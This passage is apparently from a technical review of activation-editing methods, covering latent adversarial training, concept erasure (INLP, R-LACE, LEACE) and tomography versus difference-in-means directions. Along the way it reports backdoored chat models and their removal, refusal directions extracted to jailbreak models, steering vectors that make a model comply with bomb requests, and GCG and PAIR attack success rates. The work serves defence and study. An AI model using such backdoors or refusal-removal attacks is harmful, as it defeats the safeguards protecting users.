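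The difference can change the output. Both w = (1, 1) and w = (1, 0) give these activations scores of 1 and −1. With w = (1, 1) and a budget of 0.8, the best attack on the activation with the concept is about (−0.57, −0.57). This lowers its score from 1 to −0.13, which changes the output. A push of the same length along the concept direction lowers the score only to 0.2, so the output stays the same.

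Now let the training choose w. Write y = 1 for activations that should score positive and y = −1 for those that should score negative. Under the worst attack, the margin by which the model is right is

y(w·h) − ε|w|

The scores are identical for w = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so ordinary training favours neither. Adversarial training favours (1, 0) because the last term penalises a long w. The margin is 0.2 for (1, 0) and −0.13 for (1, 1), so training turns w towards (1, 0). Once w gets there, the attack lies along the same line as the concept direction, and the later layers rely only on the part of the activation that distinguishes the two cases.

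But the training has changed only how the model uses the concept. The activations h are still (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so tomography would find the concept as easily as before.

This example holds f fixed, but training often also changes the layers before the perturbation. Such changes could remove the concept or strengthen it. If f doubled the shift from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the scores would double, but an attack with the same ε would subtract no more than before. A model that must detect harmful requests to refuse them may therefore benefit from representing harmfulness more strongly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that a refusal direction could still be extracted from a real model after the training and used to attack it.

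Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on removing knowledge also suggest that latent adversarial training leaves much of that knowledge in place. The researchers made a model worse at answering questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, then retrained it up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Without latent adversarial training, this closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between the treated model and the original. Latent adversarial training made the knowledge harder to recover, but retraining still closed 59.9 per cent of the gap.

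He et al. have some evidence from a real network that differences between activations are a poor guide to finding attacks. To save computation, they searched for perturbations on a copy of the model without a quarter of its MLP neurons, then trained the full model against those perturbations. When they kept the neurons with the largest product of activation and gradient, GCG attacks succeeded 33 per cent of the time against the trained model. When they kept the neurons whose average activity differed most between positive and negative reviews, the attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time, about the same as when they kept neurons at random (95 per cent). The result comes from one small model and one dataset, and it concerns single neurons rather than directions, but it fits the linear example, in which the gradient shows which features the model uses and the difference between classes may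 not.

### Making the perturbation shared

Using one perturbation for every prompt would bring the method closer to finding a concept direction. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this in *BEEAR* to remove backdoors. In several backdoored models, they plotted the activations of prompts with and without a trigger along their main principal components. The trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction for every prompt. This suggested that one shared vector might imitate a trigger the defender had never seen, although such a plot can hide differences along other components.

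Their adversary therefore chooses a single δ to minimise the average, over all N harmful prompts, of

L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

For most of the models, the bad answer ỹ is just the word "Sure". The attack adds δ at the last five tokens in layer 9 of 32, so δ is still five vectors rather than one. The training then alternates as before.

In seven backdoored chat models, the trigger produced harmful answers to between 82.5 and 99.2 per cent of new requests before the training, and to between 0 and 9.2 per cent afterwards. An eighth model wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks when its trigger was present, and on none after the training. In one model whose trigger came at the start of the prompt, a search for trigger words at the end took over 20 hours, and 79.2 per cent of attacks still worked afterwards. The shared perturbation took about six minutes, and 8.3 per cent still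 worked.

This is good evidence that a shared perturbation can cover triggers the defender doesn't know. It's weaker evidence that δ points the same way as the trigger's own shift, since training against a different vector might also disable the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the backdoor's purpose, such as inserting a particular web link, is very different from the bad behaviour the defender has in mind.

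Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared attacks may be easier to interpret and may target the main mechanisms behind a behaviour. One can also look for such vectors without training against them. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector of fixed length at an early layer and optimise it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying a good or a bad answer. From the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?", they learned 32 orthogonal vectors in a chat model with 14 billion parameters. Most only made the model reword its refusal, but a few made it comply, and these also worked in longer conversations on other dangerous subjects. Subtracting one of them made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces. In a smaller model, a vector learned from one arithmetic problem raised accuracy on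 others from 11 to 63 per cent.

Vectors like these behave much like concept directions, since each has a consistent effect across prompts. Mack and Turner argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must matter to the later layers, because random vectors of the same length do very little. In the linear example, a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has about 1/64 of the effect of the best one.

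A vector can have a consistent effect without being the only direction for a behaviour, though. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post that builds on this work, reports hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all make a model behave in much the same way. If the later layers respond to only one direction, w, then 800 such vectors of equal length and effect could each have at most 1/√800, or about 3.5 per cent, of the effect of an equally long vector along w. So either these vectors were far longer than necessary, or this behaviour doesn't depend on a single direction.

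In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) use a concept direction as the perturbation. While the model learns to refuse harmful requests, they remove the refusal direction from its activations, recomputing it every four training steps. This method doesn't have to search for a perturbation, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as latent adversarial training.

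To justify the substitution, they added the refusal direction to the activations and compared its effect with that of 99 random vectors of the same length. Directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. They conclude that the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation, but outranking random vectors is weak evidence for this. In the linear example with 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors would have about 4 per cent of the greatest possible effect. A vector 84 degrees away from the best attack would have 10 per cent, so it would usually rank above all 99.

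After training, Yu and colleagues compared their version of Llama-3-8B with one that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request.

| Attack | Original model | Latent adversarial training | Training without the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
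| PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

The last row favours Yu and colleagues' method, which trains on that attack, and the two models learned from different data. Even so, the separate perturbations of latent adversarial training gave little protection against the removal of one shared direction. If the adversary had been finding the refusal direction, the figure would probably be much lower than 45 per cent.

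### How many directions a defence needs

He and colleagues limited the defence rather than the attack. The adversary could push the activations in any direction, but the training could correct them only within a small subspace. They froze the model and inserted an edit at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R contains r perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and training sets R, W and b. The correction can depend on the whole activation, but it changes the activation only within the r-dimensional subspace. Any change the adversary makes outside that subspace passes through to the next layer.

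GCG attacks on a sentiment classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 97 per cent of the time without a defence. Editing 4 dimensions reduced this to 94 per cent, 16 dimensions to 87 per cent, 32 to 56 per cent and 64 to 15 per cent. Latent adversarial training of all the weights reduced it to 2 per cent. The position of the edit also mattered. In the smaller Pythia model, correcting only the last token left 61 per cent of attacks working, while correcting the last 20 tokens left 26 per cent, because attention carries the perturbation forward from earlier tokens.

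A larger subspace also gives the edit more adjustable parameters, and He and colleagues attribute the improvement to this extra capacity. The result therefore doesn't show that the attacks occupied 64 separate directions. But correcting the classifier's activations along four directions did almost nothing to protect it, even though it only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

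## The view that the adversarial game should be played over directions themselves

Linear concept erasure is also an adversarial game, but it is played over directions. One player projects directions out of a model's activations and wins if no linear classifier can then predict a concept, such as gender, better than a constant guess.

These methods need examples labeled for the concept, but not pairs of any kind. They edit activations without changing the model's weights, and they don't reward the model for behaving well.

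### Removing one classifier after another

The simplest version has no real contest. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the concept, then project out the direction the classifier uses. They train a second classifier on what is left, project out its direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.)

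Their main test used GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier at first told the two groups apart with 100 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3 per cent after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7 per cent.

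INLP can need several rounds even when removing one direction would be enough, so the number of rounds doesn't show that the vectors spread gender over dozens of directions. Suppose two activations with the concept are (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and two without it are (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The first coordinate minus the second is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, so a good classifier uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting that out leaves (3.5, 3.5) and (−2.5, −2.5) with the concept, and (2.5, 2.5) and (−3.5, −3.5) without it. The averages still differ, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything that remains. Removing the direction (1, 0) instead would turn both groups into (0, 3) and (0, −3), and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart.

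### Choosing the projection against the classifier

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the better direction by making the projection a player in the game. Let hᵢ be an activation, yᵢ its concept label, w the classifier's weights and L its loss. The game is

min over w of max over P of Σᵢ L(w·Phᵢ, yᵢ)

where P is a projection that removes k directions. One can write it as P = I − Q, where I leaves every vector unchanged and Q keeps only the part to be removed:

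Q = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ

Here u₁, …, uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors. The rank constraint is the fixed number k, and the researchers recommend the smallest k that works, because each additional direction may carry something useful.

In latent adversarial training, the perturbations to the activations serve only to train the model, and we keep the weights that have become robust to them. Here, the projection is what changes the activations, and we keep it after training and discard the classifier.

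The set of allowed projections is hard to search because a straight line between two of them leaves the set. For example, the midpoint between removing (1, 0) and removing (0, 1) halves both coordinates, which isn't a projection. The method therefore relaxes the constraint, hence its name, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure). A true projection Q has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so it removes a direction completely or not at all. The relaxed Q may have any eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that add up to k. This larger set, called the Fantope, is convex.

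The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that adjusts the matrix Q to make classification harder. After each update to Q, it moves Q back into the allowed set by shifting all the eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to between 0 and 1, with the shift chosen so that the clipped eigenvalues sum to k. At the end it rounds Q to a true projection. In a test with k = 6, six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the rounding changed little.

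Deciding when to stop training takes care because the loss oscillates, and a projection that beats the current classifier may lose to a new one. In the GloVe experiment, the researchers paused every 1,000 batches, froze the projection and trained a classifier against it until the classifier stopped improving. They kept the projection whose classifier ended with the highest loss.

They then tried the method on short biographies labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions, using the final-layer activations of the language model BERT. After each edit, they trained new classifiers to predict both labels.

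| Edit to BERT's activations | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers, and it barely reduced performance on the main task. It had a smaller effect on the profession classifier's bias. The typical gap between how often the classifier correctly recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.145 to 0.109, and only from 0.123 to 0.117 in a version of BERT fine-tuned on professions.

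The same experiment included a more conventional adversarial method, which fine-tunes BERT to predict professions while preventing a classifier from predicting gender. By the end of training, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with 99 per cent accuracy, so the information was still there. Latent adversarial training uses a different kind of adversary, but that adversary may also be too weak.

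### A condition for perfect linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that the game can be solved exactly. No linear predictor can beat the best constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

The guarantee covers every convex loss, including the usual losses for training classifiers. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction for the average activation. So if the classes share the same average activation, a linear predictor can't do better than one that makes the same prediction for every input. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to lower its loss.

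Projecting out the difference in means satisfies this condition. In the earlier watermark example, projecting out (0.6, 0.8) moves both class averages to (2.4, −1.8). The theorem also implies that when the concept has two values and R-LACE may remove only one direction, removing the difference in means is the only choice that fully defeats the adversary. R-LACE therefore uses many gradient steps to search for a vector that can be found by subtraction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as INLP's 35 rounds, while changing the rest of the space less.

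A tomography direction has the guarantee only if it lies exactly along the difference in means. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues tested a closely related method, which removes the leading principal components of the differences between ten gendered word pairs. Even after they removed ten components, a linear classifier could predict gender about as well as before.

Many edits make the class averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. This is where the covariance matrix Σ comes in, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. LEACE first rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. It then projects out the concept and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, let d be the difference in means and m the average of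 all activations. If Σ has an inverse, the whole edit reduces to

r(h) = h − [a·(h − m) / a·d] d, where a = Σ⁻¹d

The formula measures the concept along a and corrects the activation along d. In the four-point example, d is (2, 0), m is (0, 0) and a points along (1, −1), the direction the classifier used. LEACE moves (4, 3) to (3, 3) and (−2, −3) to (−3, −3), and the two activations without the concept end up at the same two points. Plain projection along d also makes the groups identical, but it deletes the first coordinate entirely, so its average squared change is 10, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE uses the second coordinate to estimate how much of the first is due to the concept, and removes only that much.

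*MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection along the difference in means is the same as LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, because the covariance matrix Σ then makes no difference. SwordBench uses plain projection partly because it has no strength to tune. LEACE has none either, but it requires estimating Σ.

Shuffling the examples within each class leaves d, m and Σ unchanged, so the formula doesn't depend on any pairing between examples.

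On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and its gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the dataset as a whole. As the INLP paper pointed out, a classifier may fail to predict gender across all biographies and still succeed among nurses. One can fit a separate edit for each profession, but only if the profession is already known.

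The smallest edit also isn't always the most useful. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the requirement that activations keep their covariance with a second label, such as profession, which requires a larger edit.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A concept can be detectable even when the activations with and without it have the same average. Suppose that along some line the activations are −2 and 2 with the concept, and −1 and 1 without it. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor can get a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. But predicting the concept whenever the activation is below −1.5 classifies three of the four correctly, which is possible because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A rule that uses the distance from zero gets all four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction between protecting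 a concept from linear predictors and making the activations independent of it, so it tests its edits against nonlinear classifiers.

Nonlinear classifiers can recover an erased concept from real activations too. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. After R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90 per cent.

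In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) report the broadest recent test on language models. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and tried to erase gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the concept more accurately than always guessing the most common label, by an average of 18.6 percentage points. After INLP, the gap was 13.7 points, with the number of rounds chosen so that accuracy on a related concept, such as profession, fell by no more than five points. The results varied by concept, and linear methods already worked for sycophancy.

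Nonlinear erasure is the obvious reply, and it has improved. Avitan and colleagues repeatedly train a neural network to detect the concept, then move each activation to confuse the network, but only along directions in which nearby natural activations also vary. Their best version starts with LEACE and a correction for differences in spread between the classes. Under the same five-point limit, it brought the average leak to 0.0 points and reached chance in 34 of the 38 cases that stayed within the limit. A similar procedure without the restriction to natural directions left a leak of 10 points.

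These results still cover only one kind of classifier, and success against one kind doesn't carry over to all. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the R-LACE game to particular nonlinear classifiers and found that the protection didn't transfer to others. The GloVe results were an early sign of this, since after INLP one standard nonlinear classifier performed at chance on the same vectors from which the neural network recovered gender.

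Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim to guarantee that no classifier can recover an erased concept. They train an encoder to compress an activation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code plus the concept label. The guarantee holds if the code is statistically independent of the concept. If the decoder also rebuilds the activation perfectly, the code has lost no other information. On the BERT biographies, their code kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent when gender accuracy was about 56 per cent. The best earlier nonlinear method kept about 61 per cent at the same gender accuracy, even though it used profession labels.

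Training only approximates these two conditions, and the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. In the biographies, profession and gender are correlated, so perfectly erasing gender must also remove some information about profession. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damage unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

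How much this matters depends on what the network does with the edited activations. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues advise using linear erasure only where a linear classifier comes next, such as at the last layer of a network. An edit in a middle layer feeds into many nonlinear steps, any of which might recover the concept. But the network may not use everything a trained probe can recover, and there is some evidence that networks rely heavily on the part that a linear classifier can recover. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes what later layers receive. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A similar method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to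 3.24, probably because it damaged other features as well. Using that method alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

The choice between linear and nonlinear edits seems to matter less for steering than for erasure. Simai and colleagues used their decoder to make Qwen2.5-7B's continuations less toxic, and compared it with adding one fixed vector. The toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with the decoder and to 0.076 with the fixed vector. Both methods produced text of roughly equal relevance to the prompt, though the decoder's was somewhat more fluent.

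A linear edit can also stop working if the model continues to train. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that a network can learn to move the concept into directions that a frozen LEACE edit doesn't cover. The paper's method refits the edit every five passes through the training data to prevent this. Yu and colleagues guard against the same problem by recomputing the refusal direction as they train.

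## Whether pairing decides which direction is found

The difference in means and LEACE use only averages and covariances, so their results don't depend on which example with the concept is paired with which example without it. Tomography compares examples two at a time, so pairing them differently can produce a completely different direction. How much the pairing matters depends on how far the concept shifts the activations compared with everything else that varies between inputs.

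### What a pair cancels

Suppose that each activation is the sum of two parts. One is a context c, which covers everything about the input except the concept. The other is a shift v, which is there only if the concept is. (In this section v is the whole shift, so its length needn't be one.) The two members of a counterfactual pair have the same context, so subtracting one from the other gives

(c + v) − c = v

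In a random pair, the second member has its own context, c′, and the difference is

(c + v) − c′ = v + (c − c′)

Tomography looks for the unit vector w along which the squared differences are largest on average. Suppose that the two classes have the same average context, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the contexts. Over many random pairs, the average squared difference along w is

(w·v)² + 2wᵀΣw

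The first term comes from the concept. The second is the variance of the contexts along w, counted twice because each difference contains two contexts. The second-moment matrix of the differences is vvᵀ + 2Σ, and tomography returns its top eigenvector.

With counterfactual pairs, the second term disappears and tomography finds the direction of v. With random pairs, it finds that direction only if the concept outweighs the variation in context. Otherwise it returns the direction in which contexts vary most, or a direction between that one and v if the contexts vary at an oblique angle to v. Collecting more pairs only gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong direction.

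For example, let v be (2, 0), and let the contexts vary only along the second axis, with a standard deviation of 3. The differences between random pairs then have a mean square of 2² = 4 along the concept axis and 2 × 3² = 18 along the context axis, so tomography returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the concept. A detector that used this direction would do no better than chance, and projecting it out would not remove the concept. Tomography would return the concept direction only if the standard deviation of the contexts were below √2, or about 1.4.

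The pairs don't have to match perfectly. If the two partners' contexts have correlation ρ, the context term falls from 18 to 18(1 − ρ), which is less than 4 once ρ is above about 0.78. Even when the pairs are random, the template that Zou and colleagues use may also help. It puts every stimulus into the same wording and includes a question about the concept, which probably makes the contexts more alike and the shift larger at the token they record. For functions such as honesty, they process the same text under two instructions, so those pairs are already close to counterfactual.

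Some implementations, including those of Wu and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues, scale each difference to length one, which stops the pairs with the most dissimilar contexts from dominating. If the contexts in the example follow a normal distribution, the scaled differences have an average square of about 0.42 on the concept axis and 0.58 on the context axis. These values are much closer than the unscaled 4 and 18, but tomography still returns the context axis. With scaling, it would return the concept axis if the standard deviation of the contexts were below about 2.3. Scaling probably helps less in a real network, because contexts vary along many axes at once and most differences therefore already have similar lengths.

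So far, exactly one member of each pair has had the concept, which requires labels. If we draw pairs blindly from a pool in which half the examples have the concept, about half of the pairs will have two members with it or none. In those pairs the shift cancels, leaving only the difference between contexts. The second moment becomes ½vvᵀ + 2Σ. In the example, this gives 2 for the concept and 18 for the context, or about 0.21 and 0.79 with scaling.

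The covariance matrix of the pooled activations is ¼vvᵀ + Σ, and the second moment of the differences between blind pairs is twice that. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, so without scaling, tomography on blind pairs returns the first principal component of the pooled activations, which can be computed without any pairing.

### What the difference in means gets from the same data

With 500 examples per class, the difference in means in this example has an error of about 0.19 along the context axis (the square root of 9/500 + 9/500), so its direction is typically off by about 5 degrees. With 5,000 examples per class, it would typically be off by less than 2 degrees. The random pairs therefore contained the information needed to find v. Averaging recovers v because the contexts are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel, whereas tomography squares them first, so they can't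 cancel.

But the contexts cancel only if they have the same average in both classes. Suppose the contexts of examples with the concept averaged 1 higher on the second axis, as might happen if most of the smiling people in a collection of photographs were women. As we added examples, the difference in means would approach (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from v, so more data would not remove the error. Counterfactual pairs would prevent this error too. Matched data can therefore improve the difference in means, even though the formula ignores which examples are paired.

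Real activations have many context axes, and the errors along all of them add up. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured the stability of the difference in means by splitting 250 pairs of matched sentences into two halves and computing the direction from each. The average cosine similarity between the two directions (1 means identical) was 0.966 to 0.975 in seven language models, but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B.

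Henry models the similarity between two such estimates as 1/(1 + k/n), where n is the number of pairs in each. One would expect this form if k is the average squared noise in one difference divided by the squared length of v. (In the example above, k would be 18/4, or 4.5.) The fitted k was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching a similarity of 0.95 would take around 930 pairs for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2, though these figures extrapolate from a fitted curve. An unstable direction can also make erasure fail. When Henry projected out the estimated directions, a classifier still detected the concepts in Gemma-2-2B as well as before, scoring about 0.95, while in GPT-2 the score fell from 0.995 to 0.64.

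### When subtracting the average removes the concept

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that tomography fails when every difference between counterfactual pairs equals v, although the derivation above suggests that such pairs are ideal for it. The differences then don't vary, so no direction has the greatest variance and the first principal component is undefined. The average of the differences is still exactly v.

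The objection is correct for one version of the calculation. Let μ be the average difference and C the covariance matrix of the differences around that average. Their second moment is

C + μμᵀ

Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, μ, which leaves only C. If we always subtract the example without the concept from the example with it, μ equals v, so subtracting it removes the concept. Nothing then remains if the pairs are perfect counterfactuals, while random pairs leave 2Σ. In the example with random pairs, the concept's contribution falls from 4 to 0 and the context's stays at 18. Tomography then returns a context axis even if the concept is much stronger than the context.

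The one exception is a shift that is stronger in some pairs than in others, for example because some watermarks are faint and others bold. The differences then still vary along v after we subtract their average, so the first component can recover v if they don't vary more along any other direction.

Both remedies from the earlier watermark example answer the objection. One is not to subtract the average. The other is to vary the order of subtraction, as Beaglehole and colleagues do at random and Zou and colleagues do by reversing every other difference. Identical differences then become a mixture of v and −v, which varies a great deal, and only along v. If the signs have an average of m, subtracting the average difference leaves about

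C + (1 − m²)μμᵀ

When the order is fixed, m is 1 and the concept disappears, but equal numbers of each sign make m 0 and preserve all of it. Even a 60 to 40 split, which gives an m of 0.2, keeps 96 per cent of the concept's contribution.

Descriptions of linear artificial tomography often omit whether the average is subtracted before principal component analysis. *Why Representation Engineering Works* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, defines the input to this analysis as positive minus negative for every pair. The result depends on whether the software subtracts the average difference, as standard routines do.

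Squaring makes signs a problem for tomography, but it also means that tomography, unlike the difference in means, doesn't need to know which member of a pair has the concept. In Henry's original data for exfiltration, the labels were reversed in about 72 per cent of pairs. If the pairs were otherwise alike, the difference in means would have been (0.28 − 0.72)v, or −0.44v, which is less than half the right length and points in the opposite direction. Tomography without averaging would have found the same axis as with correct labels, but it wouldn't have determined the sign. Henry corrected the labels before running the comparison described below.

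### What Im and Li's experiments add

Im and Li also prove that adding the average difference to the activations without the concept brings them closer to their partners with the concept, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other fixed steering vector. This follows because an average minimises squared error. The result also holds for random pairs and gives the same vector, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. The proof concerns distances between activations, so whether the vector also has the best effect on a model's answers has to be tested.

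They tested it on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question, once with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. Adding the average difference gave the answer that showed the behaviour an average probability of 71 per cent across the seven behaviours, compared with 53 per cent for adding the first principal component of the differences. The average difference did better on every behaviour.

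GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Switching from subtracting the principal component to adding it changed the average rating by at most 0.46 points. The average difference vector had the largest effect for four behaviours, and the weights of a linear classifier had the largest effect for the other three, so the proof doesn't show which vector steers best.

Part of the gap may come from steering strength. Im and Li gave the principal component a length of one and multiplied it by at most 3, while the average difference kept its natural length. A vector in the right direction could have failed because it was too short. But when they plotted the activations for corrigibility, the examples with and without the behaviour differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the principal component, so a longer vector wouldn't have helped there.

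Their definition always takes positive minus negative and then finds the direction of greatest variance, so the lost average is an obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. If the desired answer is A in some questions and B in others, the two members of a pair differ in the letter as well as in the behaviour. If ℓ is the difference between the activations for A and B, the paired differences are v + ℓ for some questions and v − ℓ for others. With equal numbers of each, ℓ cancels in the average. But the second moment is vvᵀ + ℓℓᵀ, with or without random signs, so tomography finds the letter direction if ℓ is longer than v.

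Another of Im and Li's results fits this explanation. The first principal component of the activations, without any pairing, also gave an average probability of 53 per cent, and its scores for individual behaviours were almost the same. A large difference between letters would dominate both calculations. In any case, a pair that a person would consider matched may still differ in something that affects the network's activations more than the concept does.

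### Random pairs in AxBench

Wu and colleagues paired their data in a way that the derivation suggests should be hard for tomography. For each concept they had 72 passages that expressed it and 72 that didn't. They pooled the activations of all the tokens and paired them at random. If the two kinds of passage had similar numbers of tokens, about half of the pairs contained no contrast between the concept's presence and its absence.

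Pairing single tokens probably makes the concept direction harder to find. The activations for "the" and "bridge" differ in many ways unrelated to the passage's subject, and a token in a passage about bridges may itself have little to do with bridges. Unlike Zou and colleagues' method, the experiment used no template that asked about the concept. It did subtract the average difference, but this does little harm here because random pairing already mixes the signs of the differences.

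The table gives their detection scores by layer. Guessing would score 0.5. The middle column is for the first principal component of the activations from passages with the concept, computed without taking differences.

| Model and layer | Tomography | Principal component without pairs | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.809 | 0.712 | 0.946 |
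| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.572 | 0.559 | 0.955 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.725 | 0.622 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.942 |

Tomography does only slightly better than the principal component computed without pairs, which is consistent with blind pairing contributing little. Tomography's scores also vary much more between layers than those of the difference in means. This makes sense if the direction tomography finds depends on which source of variation is largest at each layer.

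The gap in steering was also largest at the earlier layer of each model. At layer 20 of the larger model, tomography scored 0.127 out of 2 and the difference in means scored 0.322. At layer 31, the scores were 0.134 and 0.158, so neither direction steered the model well there.

These results don't isolate the effect of pairing, because the difference in means also used labels and tomography didn't. Wu and colleagues didn't try matched pairs either. The high scores for the difference in means may also overstate how well it works. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept, while the model under study wrote those without it, often in response to a different kind of instruction. The average difference between the two sets therefore includes some differences in authorship and genre. The test data included harder passages, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense, but a classifier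 that only counted words still scored 0.914, so many of these concepts were evidently easy to recognise from vocabulary.

However, labels alone don't make tomography reliable. In Beaglehole and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, tomography had an F1 score of 0.850 at detecting untruthful answers, close to logistic regression's 0.872. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. At detecting toxic chats, tomography scored 0.160 and logistic regression 0.609. Class imbalance affects F1, so the directions may not account for all of the difference between the two tasks. But the derivation predicts uneven results like these, because the ratio of concept to context will differ from one dataset to another.

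### Matched pairs in 102 comparisons

Henry provides the closest test of tomography on matched pairs of text. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps*, from May 2026, claimed an advantage over principal components of paired differences without measuring it. The second version, from August, withdrew the claim and reported a comparison whose design Henry had preregistered. The comparison covered 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, certainty and urgency, in six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, for 102 combinations of concept and model.

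Each concept had 250 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in a pair were small edits of each other. Henry used 200 pairs to find the directions and 50 to test them, without splitting any pair, so that a near-copy of a test sentence couldn't appear in the training data. He computed the principal component from the differences without subtracting their average. He fitted both methods at the same two layers, one where the two classes were furthest apart and one just after the layers in which the concept's direction forms.

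On the detection measure used in AxBench, the difference in means did better by 0.0045 at the first of these layers and by 0.0071 at the second. It did better on average in all six models, but the gap was small enough to count as practically equivalent under the rule Henry had set in advance. The median cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99, an angle of roughly 7 degrees. In AxBench, the gap between tomography and the difference in means was 0.23.

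The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and concepts, and Henry recorded only the last token of each sentence, whereas Wu and colleagues used every token. Still, the size of the change is what one would expect from the derivation when matched pairs replace random ones and the calculation keeps the average.

Henry's results also suggest that the methods' detection scores differ more when their directions are less similar. Of the 204 comparisons, 102 at each of two layers, 111 had nearly identical directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and their scores differed by only 0.003. The difference in means scored higher by 0.139 in the 26 comparisons where the similarity was below 0.90, and by 0.025 in the remaining 67. The rank correlation between the agreement of the directions and the gap in scores was 0.84, which supports this pattern. The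 exact sizes of the gaps are less reliable, because the three figures imply an overall gap of nearly 0.03, several times the averages that Henry reports.

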